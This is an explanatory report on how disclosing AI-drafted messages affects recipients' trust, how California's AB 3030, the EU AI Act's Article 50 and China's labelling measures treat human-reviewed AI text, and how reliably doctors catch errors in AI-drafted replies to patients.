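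In a teacher's notes on the 13 experiments, Glessmer (2025) reports that people lost the most trust when someone else revealed their AI use. Schilke and Reimann write in an article for the University of Arizona that a sender can either disclose AI use and risk a backlash, or stay silent and risk a bigger one later.

*The disclosure dilemma* (2025), a conference paper on public health messages with 1,500 participants, reports that disclosing AI use at the start made the message less credible and that readers retained 17% less of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. When readers found out only afterwards, they trusted the institution less and thought it less transparent. A hospital that writes to the same patients for years would presumably worry more about damage to its own reputation than about a single message being less effective.

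A purely self-interested sender might still prefer silence. If a sender loses an amount of trust *D* by admitting AI use and *E* by being exposed, and the chance of exposure is *q*, then staying silent loses *qE* on average. Admission is therefore better for the sender only if *q* is greater than *D*/*E*. If exposure loses twice as much trust as admission, the chance of exposure would have to be more than half. A single email to an unsuspecting recipient seldom carries that much risk, so senders have a motive to avoid labels. The risk is higher for a manager who sends AI drafts every day, because the chance of a slip grows and one discovery can cast doubt on all the earlier messages.

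The Vanderbilt office fell between the two, because it disclosed its use of AI in small print, but many people learned of this from a newspaper story that read like an exposé.

### Why the rating falls

The disclosure penalty predates ChatGPT. In 2019, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that people trusted Airbnb hosts less if they suspected that AI had written the hosts' profiles, but only when they saw a mixture of AI and human profiles. In 2022, Yihe Liu and colleagues reported that senders of invitations and condolences seemed less warm when AI had helped them. In 2023, Jess Hohenstein and colleagues found that people judged a conversation partner more negatively if they thought the partner was using suggested replies. The ideas in these studies are more useful than the numbers, because the tools were far weaker than today's.

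The simplest explanation for the penalty is that AI-written messages take less effort. According to signalling theory, which economists developed to explain how people convince others of qualities that can't be observed directly, a signal is more credible if it is hard to fake. A long, thoughtful apology used to take time, but a chatbot can produce one in seconds. In Zhu and Molnar's second experiment, participants who knew that AI had written the message gave lower estimates of the sender's time and mental effort, and of how accurately the words reflected the sender's feelings. Dolan reports that the estimates of mental effort and accuracy together fully accounted for the penalty statistically. However, the analysis can't establish the direction of cause, because participants who had already decided that the sender was lazy would probably also give a low estimate of the sender's effort.

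According to Glessmer, students in one of Schilke and Reimann's experiments trusted a teacher less for using AI to grade a test than for using a teaching assistant. Both save the teacher work, so saved effort alone does not explain the difference. Perhaps students expect an assistant to exercise judgment, or perhaps they are used to assistants.

Another explanation is that the message seems less sincere. Sincerity overlaps with effort, but a sender can have one without the other. A hasty "so sorry, my fault" can be sincere, and an apology may not sound like the sender even after an hour of work with a chatbot. Lee (2026), writing in Korean in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, reports that researchers in Shenzhen and Cardiff tested sincerity directly in October 2026. Their participants, mostly Chinese students, took the part of a teacher who received an apology (546 people) or a thank-you letter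 (561 people) with a clear hint of AI use, an ambiguous hint or none. The clearer the hint, the less sincere the message seemed. The hints accounted for about 14% of the variation in the apology experiment and 9% in the thank-you experiment. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found that a loss of perceived authenticity also explained lower ratings of creative writing, and that several interventions meant to reduce the penalty failed.

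People may also object because using AI breaks a norm about how someone should do the job. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a later paper by Schilke and Reimann, divides this objection into three parts: the practice seems unusual, the person seems less committed to the work, and the result seems less authentic. AI drafting will stop seeming unusual as it spreads, so that part of the penalty should fade, but people will have no obvious reason to see more commitment or authenticity in an AI draft. Some evidence supports a norm that has little to do with a sender's laziness. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain about political campaigns that contact voters. Respondents judged contact from a chatbot less acceptable than contact from a human campaigner, even though the chatbot was not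 posing as anyone.

In September 2025, Khadpe and colleagues offered a more precise account, in which an AI label makes a message weaker evidence of either a warm or a cold character. They call evidence *diagnostic* if it helps to tell a warm person from a cold one. To measure this, they asked participants to rate from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate this way, and then a cold person. They divided the warm rating by the sum of the two. A score of 0.5 means that the message is not diagnostic of warmth.

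In the first study, with 119 participants, an apology without a label scored 0.75 and a message blaming the recipient, also without a label, scored 0.39. With the note "parts of this message were written with the help of AI", both scored 0.50. The increase for the blaming message was not statistically significant by itself.

If labels only weaken the evidence, admitting to AI help should not make a sender of cold messages seem less warm, and might even make them seem warmer. This prediction does not follow from a general dislike of AI. A second study tested it by having 280 people rate, from 1 to 7, the warmth of "John", who sent one of four messages.

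| John's message | Without a label | With an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The AI label significantly lowered how warm John seemed when he gave thanks or apologised, but not when he boasted or blamed. This supports only the weaker form of the prediction. With about 35 people in each group, the study was too small to rule out a small penalty for the cold messages, and their slight gains in warmth could be chance. *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (Dunn, 2026) reports a similar result from a different University of Michigan study. People are more likely to question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages than of negative ones.

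However, labels lowered ratings of John's competence from 4.70 to 4.09 across the four messages, with no clear difference between them, so cold messages still carried a penalty. Half of the reasons participants gave for John's use of AI were that he needed help to find the words, and only 9 of 145 were about bad character. Effort and skill therefore seem to explain the lower competence ratings, while the weaker-evidence account better explains the warmth ratings. If participants had marked John down simply for being lazy, they should also have rated him as colder when he used AI to help him blame someone, but they didn't.

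### Rating a message and acting on it

In all these studies, an experimenter told participants about the AI and then immediately asked for their opinion, but ordinary readers can miss a label. In a German experiment on a short nutrition text, only about 42% of the people who saw an AI label recalled that the text had named any source, and the label had little effect on their ratings (Hedrih, 2026, *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*). Even in the Macquarie study, where the information was hard to overlook, 22% of those told that AI was the sole author could not correctly say who had written the text.

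People who do notice a label may still act on the message. In an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, labelling political arguments as AI-written did not make them less persuasive, although most participants believed the labels (Hedrih, 2026, in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*). Someone can think less of a sender and still accept the argument, just as a patient could feel slightly let down by an AI-drafted reply but still take the tablets as directed.

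*Playful AI in Professional Email* (Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 121 employees at six companies sent 16,880 real emails over three weeks. The employees wrote some emails unaided, and GPT-5 rewrote others in either a playful or a professional tone. Neither kind of rewriting directly changed how many emails recipients opened, how many they answered or how fast they replied.

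Ben-Zion and Lazebnik do not mention telling recipients about the AI in their summary of the design, and comparing tones did not require it, so the result most likely describes undisclosed AI editing. It is consistent with Zhu and Molnar's finding that people treat an unlabeled message as human, but it is not evidence that a label would be harmless. The AI also rewrote emails the employees had written instead of composing new ones.

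The researchers did find that a sender's more positive emails were more likely to be answered (odds ratio 3.32) and opened (2.05), and they conclude that AI affects engagement through tone. That conclusion should be treated with caution because recipients generally decide whether to open an email before reading most of it. Part of the link between tone and opening must therefore come from something else, such as a cheerful subject line or people writing more warmly to colleagues who answer them.

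Evidence on what recipients do after a disclosure is scarcer. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of AI in news writing, recorded whether readers checked sources and subscribed, as well as their questionnaire answers. Questionnaire answers and subscriptions showed a loss of trust only when the disclosure was detailed, but a single line was enough to make readers check sources more. For someone who receives an AI-drafted letter, the most useful effect of a label may be that it prompts them to check the facts.

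### A label that adds "reviewed by a human"

Studies that directly test labels like "Drafted by AI and reviewed by Dr. Lee" on messages to patients are hard to find, and the related evidence is mixed.

Recipients seem to read a bare AI label as a sign that nobody checked the text. Sahebi and colleagues cite experiments by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, who found that people rated headlines labeled as AI-generated less accurate because they assumed that no human had overseen them. The employees in Cardon's study apparently assumed the same about their managers' messages. Labeling a message as human-checked should therefore recover some of the lost trust. The Macquarie results don't isolate the effect of review. Trust in the email's sender was 1.27 points higher when JT had used AI as a helper than when AI had worked without oversight, but the two descriptions also differed in who had done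 the writing.

Other results suggest that recipients do not give much credit for human involvement. Glessmer quotes *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), in which Shruthi Shekar and colleagues found that labeling medical answers as the work of a "doctor assisted by AI" did not significantly improve their ratings, though the label did not indicate that the doctor had checked the answers. None of the ways Schilke and Reimann framed disclosure prevented the loss of trust. When the Macquarie participants explained their views on disclosure, only 2.3% of the coded remarks were that it depended on human checking and proofreading.

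People's preferences about labels are a poor guide to the labels' effects. About two-thirds of the participants in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* wanted detailed labels, the kind that reduced trust. At Duke, 893 patients ranked five statements, and the most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". That wording sounds reassuring but would be misleading if the doctor had merely approved the draft, because it names the doctor as the writer and leaves out the word "AI".

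A better experiment would send patients the same explanation of a blood test with either no note or one of three notes: "drafted by AI", "drafted by AI and reviewed by Dr. Lee", or a statement that Dr. Lee had compared every value with the laboratory report. Some of the explanations should contain an error. If "reviewed" raises trust equally in correct and faulty explanations, it reassures patients without helping them tell whether anyone checked the explanation.

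### An unfair stigma or a correct inference?

The penalty can be read as a prejudice. The Duke patients were less satisfied with a reply labeled as AI-written even when a physician had written it, so their reaction did not depend on the quality of the text. Cardon's employees and Schilke and Reimann's participants also condemned others for doing what they did themselves. Schilke and Reimann even found that people trusted an AI working alone more than a person who used AI for the same task, which is difficult to justify if the person adds any judgment at all. The penalty also falls on people who have good reasons to use AI. The man who writes with a single switch, for example, would probably seem less competent to his friend if he labeled his message.

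The other reading is that disclosure gives recipients accurate information about the sender's effort. In Zhu and Molnar's story, Alex left the whole thank-you letter to a chatbot. Participants who knew this rated Alex lower for lack of effort, while those who didn't know gave Alex credit for effort Alex hadn't made. On this reading, the uninformed ratings are the mistaken ones, and the apparent penalty only removes unearned credit. The results also support this reading because they are more selective than a blanket prejudice against AI would be. Light editing lowers ratings only slightly, warm messages lose more than cold ones, and people object more to AI in messages of sympathy than in routine information.

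Neither reading settles whether the penalty is the right size. Alex, JT and John are fictional, so nobody can compare what recipients inferred about them with the truth. Researchers would need real senders, records of how long each sender spent on a message and how carefully they checked it, and recipients who rate the senders with and without a label. The label would be informing people if it made ratings match the senders' actual care more closely, but it would be a stigma if it lowered ratings equally for careful and careless senders.

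Until someone runs that experiment, which reading is more plausible depends on the message. A sender who doesn't disclose that AI wrote a condolence note, an apology or a letter of thanks withholds what the recipient most wants to know. But labeling a test result only "written by AI" when the doctor has checked it encourages the patient to conclude, wrongly, that no doctor was involved. Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to know the source of what they read about their care, even if knowing makes them a little less satisfied. This is persuasive, since a health system that hides a fact because patients would mind it is managing their opinion against their interests. But the same argument implies that patients also have a right to know that the doctor checked the message.

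Saying nothing about how a message was written may also come to hurt people who write their own. In the Shenzhen and Cardiff experiments, participants who first watched a 90-second video about AI in everyday conversation were more suspicious of a later message that contained no hint of AI, and rated it less sincere. Zhu and Molnar's uncertain group likewise rated Alex slightly lower without knowing how Alex had written the email. As more recipients suspect AI, a friend who spends an evening on a letter will get less credit for it and will have no easy way to prove they wrote it.

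## Laws that waive the label after human review

Recipients tend to think less of a sender who discloses AI use, so senders have a motive to leave the label off. Two recent laws let them do so if a person has reviewed the text. California's law covers messages about a patient's health, and the European Union's covers texts published to inform the public. Both specify who must disclose AI use and in which texts. California's legislators did not define "review", while EU officials have described in some detail what a reviewer must do.

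### California's AB 3030

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires a disclaimer when hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. The message must say that AI generated it and explain clearly how the patient can contact a human. The disclaimer goes at the beginning of a letter or email, stays visible throughout an online chat, and comes at the start and end of a phone call. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 28 September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025.

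Messages about appointments, bills and other administrative matters need neither the disclaimer nor the instructions, but it is not always obvious which messages are administrative. ATA Action (2024), a telehealth trade group, supported the bill but warned that "patient clinical information", the term that triggers the duty, was broad and would need clarifying. A reminder to book a check-up is presumably administrative, but one that mentions the patient's diabetes may not be.

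A single sentence waives both duties if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the AI's message. A patient who receives a reviewed message may therefore get no contact instructions either, perhaps because legislators assumed the patient could write back to the doctor.

The act defines "clinic", "health facility" and several other terms, but not "read" or "reviewed". Courts usually assume that every word in a statute adds something, so "reviewed" should mean more than "read", but how much more is unclear. The act does not require the reviewer to check facts, look at the patient's record or have the power to change the text, and it does not require anyone to record that the review took place. It also does not explicitly require the review to happen before the message is sent, although the waiver would make little sense otherwise.

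The reviewer can be anyone licensed or certified under the part of California's professional code that covers the health professions. A nurse could therefore review a message sent under a doctor's name, and the waiver would apply even if the doctor never saw it. This may be sensible if the nurse knows the patient well, but the patient will think the message is from the doctor.

Doctors who use Stanford's tool review each draft before sending it, so the act doesn't require a disclaimer on their messages. A doctor who only skims a draft has still read it and could claim to have reviewed it, and the act's wording gives a regulator little basis to dispute that claim.

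A licensed facility that omits a required disclaimer may face civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and could lose some of its permits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank. Physicians answer to the state's medical boards. These penalties are for omitting the notice, not for medical errors. Metnick, Spinelli and Watson (2024), lawyers at Sheppard Mullin, point out in *California Passes Law Regulating Generative AI Use in Healthcare* that the act does not regulate what the messages say and does little to remove providers' potential liability for using AI. A doctor who approves a wrong explanation would presumably be responsible for it much as if they had written it.

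### How the waiver entered the bill

Assemblymember Lisa Calderon introduced AB 3030 in February 2024 without a waiver. By mid-April, the bill required a disclaimer on every AI-generated message it covered and allowed a provider who had reviewed the message to say so in the disclaimer. The Assembly's privacy committee then proposed requiring every reviewed letter or email to state that AI had generated it and that a human had reviewed it.

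The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 23 April, explains that generative AI can invent facts. The disclaimer was meant to let patients read AI-generated messages with "an appropriate degree of skepticism". The analysis gives the example of an AI assistant that tells an elderly patient to swallow thirty Tylenol tablets, though the committee knew of no such case. Calderon agreed to drop a clause that protected providers from licensing penalties for omitting the disclaimer. The committee thought this protection would encourage the use of AI "at the cost of patient safety".

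No organisation had registered a position on the bill in April, but the California Hospital Association opposed it by the time it reached the Senate's health committee on 26 June. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Health* (2024), Calderon accepted committee amendments meant to "strike a balance and address opposition's concerns", and described the bill as requiring disclosure when no licensed professional had reviewed the message. The hospital association's lobbyist, Mark Farouk, said it would drop its opposition. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, declared itself neutral, and no senator asked a question.

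The next day's version, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), replaced the "reviewed by a human" label with the waiver. The change was easy to miss. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024), prepared for an August meeting, lists the waiver among the recent amendments but further on describes the old label as if it were still in the bill.

Nobody at the hearing explained why a reviewed message should carry no label at all. Metnick and colleagues report that several state medical associations supported the waiver because they feared that requiring a label on reviewed messages would discourage providers from using time-saving AI. Their account is second-hand, but it fits the sequence of events.

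In their joint August letter, *AB 3030 (Calderon)*, the two associations acknowledged that patients want to know whether messages "really came from those providers or were generated by AI" (Farouk and Soares, 2024). An AI draft that a provider has reviewed is both, and the amended bill let providers send it without telling patients about the AI.

The waiver makes more sense if the label is meant to identify the sender than if it is meant to warn patients about AI errors. At the June hearing, Calderon argued that patients should know who they are communicating with, and a representative of the Medical Board spoke of distinguishing a human provider from a software program. A doctor who reviews and sends a message is arguably the one communicating, so on this view the patient needs no notice. But the Assembly committee wanted patients to be sceptical of content that AI might have invented. Review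 reduces that risk, but a reviewer can miss an error, and a patient who does not know about the AI has less reason to look for one.

### What counts as review in Europe

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets out the act's transparency duties and took effect on 2 August 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026). On 20 July, the European Commission (2026) approved the content of guidelines on the article but deferred formal adoption until all the language versions were ready. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national regulators to use them as their main reference.

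Article 50(4) applies to deployers that publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose the AI's role unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The exemption requires both, so a well-checked text still needs a label if nobody holds editorial responsibility for it.

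The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set a demanding test for human review. One or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgment must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. The alternative, editorial control, requires a responsible editor to exercise real control over the text and have the authority to approve, change or reject it on substantive grounds.

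Under the guidelines, correcting spelling and grammar also does not count as review, nor does having an editorial policy, running automated checks or approving a text without engaging with its substance. In one example, a website's AI-written articles need a label because a second AI edits them and a human editor then gives them only a superficial grammar check. An academic blog post that colleagues have peer-reviewed needs no label, provided that the research centre running the blog takes editorial responsibility.

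This test is close to a legal definition of substantive review, and the practices it excludes are close to a definition of token review. If it applied to doctors' messages, a doctor who checked the laboratory values would qualify for the exemption, but one who skimmed the draft would not.

The exemption also lapses if AI makes a substantive change to a text after a person has signed it off, because the European Commission then treats the text as AI-generated again. An editor who approves a newsletter and then has a chatbot shorten it must therefore label it or, presumably, review it again. AB 3030 has no such rule, so if a clinic's software translated or simplified a message after the doctor had approved it, the clinic and the regulator could disagree about whether the doctor had reviewed the message the patient received.

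Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text, including for the human review. A person, an editorial board or a company can hold it. Under the guidelines, the public should be able to find the responsible party's name and contact details, for example in a website's terms and conditions or a printed publication's colophon. A reader of an unlabeled newsletter can then find out who is responsible for it, but not that AI wrote it. The European Commission is stricter about the label itself, which it does not consider clear if it appears only in terms of use that people seldom read.

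The duty to disclose falls on the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the AI, not the employee who typed the prompt. In the Commission's example of an advertisement, a company that hires an agency is not a deployer if it doesn't control whether or how the agency uses AI. If the same reasoning applies to a ghostwritten article, the duty could fall on the agency, and the executive named as the author would have none. An organisation that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to the authorities.

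Readers would have trouble knowing when to complain, because an unlabeled text could be human-written, AI-drafted and properly reviewed, or in breach of the rules. Regulators can investigate what happened inside the organisation. Deployers can point to professional standards, or to a voluntary code of practice that includes record-keeping, to show that they reviewed a text.

### Why few messages need to pass the European test

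The European Commission's guidelines define "published" narrowly enough to exclude almost all AI-drafted messages. A text is published if it is accessible to "an indeterminate, fairly large number of unrelated, potential readers". A message to a small closed group does not qualify. The guidelines also exclude "private, interpersonal correspondence (for professional purposes)" and communications inside an organisation.

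The doctor's reply to a patient and the manager's condolence note are private professional correspondence, so Article 50(4) doesn't apply to them, no matter how carefully the sender read them. Even an email like Vanderbilt's, which went to a whole college community, would probably count as internal communication if a European university sent it.

The Commission counts texts behind a subscription as published, including a newsletter if anyone can subscribe. For the labelling rule to apply, the text must also inform readers about a matter of public interest, such as politics, public health, consumer safety or the environment. A newspaper website's summary of a town council's decision meets this condition, but an ordinary product description does not.

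Article 50(4) apparently requires neither a label nor a review when a legislator uses AI to answer 5,000 constituents individually about a bill. Each letter is different and has one intended reader, so under this definition none of them seems to be published. If the office instead posted one AI-written statement about the bill on its website, it would have to label the statement or review it properly. This result is odd because the letters could influence as many people as the statement, although checking them all would take far longer.

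Lawmakers have reasons to treat private messages differently from published text. The European Commission says Article 50 is partly meant to address misinformation, manipulation at scale and damage to democratic processes, and published text contributes more to all three than a letter does. Requiring labels on private letters would also be intrusive, hard to enforce without reading people's mail, and burdensome for people who need help to write.

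Europe's detailed test for human review covers public texts, which outsiders are most likely to check anyway. Their readers can discuss them with each other, and journalists or rivals may point out mistakes. A patient reading a message about a blood test has no other readers to discuss it with and may act on it that day.

### Messages that an AI sends itself

Article 50(1) can apply to private messages because it does not depend on publication. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. Email counts as interaction, and so does a single reply to one question. A conventional out-of-office message isn't covered because it involves no AI.

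The word "directly" causes most of the difficulty. The European Commission excludes cases in which a person stands between the AI and the recipient, such as a customer service representative who uses AI to help write replies. But it does not let a company avoid the duty merely because a human could have intervened or reviewed the AI's output. When a service mixes AI-generated and human replies, the AI-generated ones need a notice unless they were "properly reviewed and sent by humans" who are the recipient's main contacts.

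Suppose a company's AI answers customers' emails but holds each reply for ten minutes so that an employee can review or stop it. If nobody touches the reply, it goes out without an employee having reviewed or sent it, so the customer should get a notice. The customer need not get one if an employee reads each reply, corrects it where necessary and then sends it.

The guidelines do not define "properly" here. The detailed test of review belongs to Article 50(4), and the Commission does not extend it to Article 50(1). A regulator or court will have to choose between two readings. The stricter one borrows the Article 50(4) test, which would be natural, since an employee who approves replies without reading them has hardly reviewed them properly. The other relies on the guidelines' treatment of an interaction as indirect when another person, rather than the AI system, passes on the AI's output.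 Under that reading, a doctor who sends an AI draft after a glance falls outside Article 50(1), because the doctor sent it. The stricter reading better fits the warning against circumvention.

According to the European Commission, Article 50(1) covers agents that manage correspondence or negotiate contracts and can interact with people while doing so. Such an agent must disclose that it is an AI and identify the person it is acting for. Providers often cannot predict whom an agent will write to, so they should build it to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a human. That includes a human who represents a company, such as a letting agency employee.

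A tenant's rent agent would therefore have to tell the landlord at the outset that it is an AI acting for the tenant. The guidelines give the example of an agent's email with an AI label at the top. Signing as an "assistant" would be too vague, and a marker that only software can read would not be enough. One prominent notice before the first exchange usually suffices, though longer or riskier interactions may need reminders. The agent must also identify itself if the landlord asks what it is or seems confused about it.

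The exception for obviously artificial interactions is unlikely to help the agent's provider. It applies only when an average person in the relevant audience would have "almost no doubt left" that an AI is involved, and a landlord who receives fluent emails from a tenant's own account has very little reason to suspect one.

A tenant who uses the agent for a purely personal, non-professional purpose has no duties as a deployer under the act, but the company that supplies the agent must still design it to disclose that it is an AI. The landlord's protection therefore depends mainly on the agent's design. If the tenant copies the agent's draft into an ordinary email, reads it and sends it, the landlord is receiving private correspondence from a human and has no right to a notice under Article 50.

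The landlord also needs to know whether the tenant has approved the figure the agent just accepted, but the agent discloses only that it is an AI and whose interests it represents. The European Commission wants agents to identify themselves to the people instructing them at key steps, such as authorisation and validation. That may prompt the tenant to pay attention, but it doesn't require the agent to tell the landlord whether the tenant did.

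### Rules that do not depend on review

China's labelling rules place duties on AI service providers and do not exempt text that a human has reviewed. The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, require providers of covered services to attach labels that users can see. A text label can go at the beginning, middle or end of the text, and must remain in files that users download or export. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* explains that the duty covers content that could mislead or confuse the public, and gives chatbots as an example of a text service.

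A user can still get an unlabeled text by asking for one. The provider must first make clear in its service agreement that the user is responsible for labeling, and it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. A user who then publishes the text through an online platform must declare that AI generated it. The platform must also add a notice that the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated, depending on the evidence.

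An editor in Shanghai who checks every fact in an AI-written article therefore has the same duty to declare it as one who checks nothing. This rule is easier to apply than Europe's because nobody has to judge the quality of a review, but it gives the editor no extra reason to do one. It does little for private messages because the duty applies to publishing on platforms. A manager who obtains an unlabeled condolence note and emails it to an employee may not have to disclose anything. The provider's log could show where the text came from, but the measures give the employee no right to see it.

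California's abandoned label is another alternative and suits private messages better. Under the California Legislature's earlier wording, a patient would have learned that AI generated the message and a human reviewed it. Such a label would show the doctor's part, which "written by AI" alone would hide.

One argument for the waiver is that it encourages review. A clinic that dislikes labels has a stronger reason to pay for a doctor's time if review removes the label than if it only changes a few words. Labels may also become less effective when they appear on every message. The European Commission warns providers about "banner blindness", and a patient who keeps seeing the same disclaimer may soon stop reading it.

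However, the incentive is only as good as the review it produces, and California's waiver rewards anything that passes for reading and reviewing. The abandoned label would not have guaranteed a careful review either, since a doctor who had barely looked at a message could still have sent it with the words "reviewed by a human", which might have reassured the patient. But the clinic would at least have made a statement that could turn out to be false, whereas a clinic that relies on the waiver gives the patient no statement to question.

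The abandoned label would also have served the patient better because a patient told that AI drafted an explanation and a doctor reviewed it can decide to check a surprising claim or ask the doctor about it. Under the waiver, the patient cannot tell a reviewed AI draft from a message the doctor wrote unaided, or from an AI message that the clinic unlawfully left unlabeled.

### Four messages under three sets of rules

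The table applies each jurisdiction's rules to four messages sent within that jurisdiction. In these examples, the manager read the condolence note before sending it, and the rent agent sends its emails without the tenant's approval. The newsletter is an AI-written update on heatwaves and health that a city posts on a public online platform. The first three answers for China are for text that came from a covered AI service.

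| Message | California's AB 3030 | EU AI Act, Article 50 | China's labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's reply about a blood test | Disclaimer and contact instructions, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it | No notice if the doctor properly reviewed and sent it; unclear if the doctor only glanced at it | The AI service labels the draft unless the user asks for unlabeled text; no clear duty on the doctor to declare it |
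| Manager's condolence note | Not covered | No notice, because it is private correspondence that a human reviewed and sent | The same as for the doctor's reply, with no clear duty on the manager |
| Agent's rent negotiation | Not covered | The agent must disclose that it is an AI and that it acts for the tenant | The AI service may have to label the text; no specific duty to name the tenant |
| Public newsletter on heatwaves | Not covered, because it is not about a patient's own health | Label, unless it has had substantive human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility | The city must declare the AI content, even if a person has reviewed it |

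## How well people review AI drafts

California's waiver and Europe's exemption both rest on the assumption that a person who reviews an AI draft will catch its mistakes. Most of the evidence on whether people do comes from health care, where hospitals have been trying out AI-drafted replies to patients' messages since 2023.

### Five steps and the traces they leave

Suppose a mother writes to the family doctor that her son has been vomiting since yesterday, is very thirsty and keeps going to the toilet. The AI drafts a reply about stomach bugs that advises rest and fluids. A substantive review of this draft has roughly five steps, some of which leave a trace in the audit log, the time-stamped record of what each user opened and did.

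| Step | What the doctor does here | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Read the incoming message | Notices the thirst as well as the vomiting | When the doctor opened the message |
| Form a view | Wonders about diabetes | Nothing |
| Check facts against the record | Looks up the boy's medicines and past results | Which parts of the record the doctor opened |
| Look for omissions | Sees that the draft never tells the mother to get urgent help | Nothing, unless the doctor adds something |
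| Edit or reject the draft | Discards it and phones the mother | The changed text or the unused draft |

The steps that would protect the boy, forming a view and looking for omissions, happen in the doctor's head. His symptoms can be signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a diabetes complication that needs emergency treatment. Every sentence in the draft about stomach bugs may be true, so a fact check alone, the minimum in the European guidelines, could pass it.

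### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area read 18 invented patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edit the replies before sending them. Four drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them as a typo in a drug's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach bug.

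In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and at least 13 physicians missed any given error. Only one corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply. Just five flagged the problem in a reply about a child.

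Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer examined the substance.

In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% found them trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use. Their confidence did not reliably reflect whether they had caught the errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found a similar mismatch among 36 people who checked code written by an AI agent. Participants readily noticed defects that made a test fail, but they often missed silent defects while feeling highly confident. A doctor reviewing a faulty draft faces the same problem, because no error message appears when a reply fails to mention diabetes.

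Biro's simulation had only 20 participants, so although 13 of 20 is 65%, the true rate for similar physicians could plausibly lie between about 43% and 82%. The patients were invented, and physicians may take more care when a real person will act on the reply. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, which may be a higher or lower rate than a real system produces. All the participants worked from AI drafts, so the results do not show how many mistakes they would have made writing their own replies.

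In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, both from scratch and by editing drafts from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Other surgeons from the group rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them. They rated answers as harmful 14 times when the answers were written from scratch and 7 times when they began as drafts. This doesn't contradict Biro, because the questions were general, with no patient record to check, and the researchers planted no errors. But it does suggest that an imperfectly reviewed draft can be safer than what a busy doctor would have written unaided.

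### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of searching for information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation, like a physician who passes on outdated vaccination advice. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, like a physician who reads a draft about stomach bugs and never thinks of diabetes.

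Wrong AI suggestions can make reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions presented as coming from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise helped but still left a large drop. It is plausible, according to the review, that fluent, assured prose makes people defer even more, but the review identified no study that had tested this directly.

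When a helpful system fails, people can also do worse than they would have without it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) tested software that warned of prescribing mistakes. The software cut errors by 58.8% when its advice was correct, but when it failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did without any software.

People are least likely to catch an error when the system has usually been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. A doctor clearing an inbox in the evening works under similar conditions. Biro and colleagues suspect that reliability also affected the physicians in their study, since 14 of the 18 drafts contained no serious error and may have made the physicians less attentive to the other four.

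### Why a missing sentence is hard to spot

Reviewers can check a false statement against the record, but they can find an omission only if they already know what a good reply would contain. *For the record* describes this difficulty in a review of AI-written clinical notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians correcting such notes often change names, doses and details of tests. These are all details they can see in the draft.

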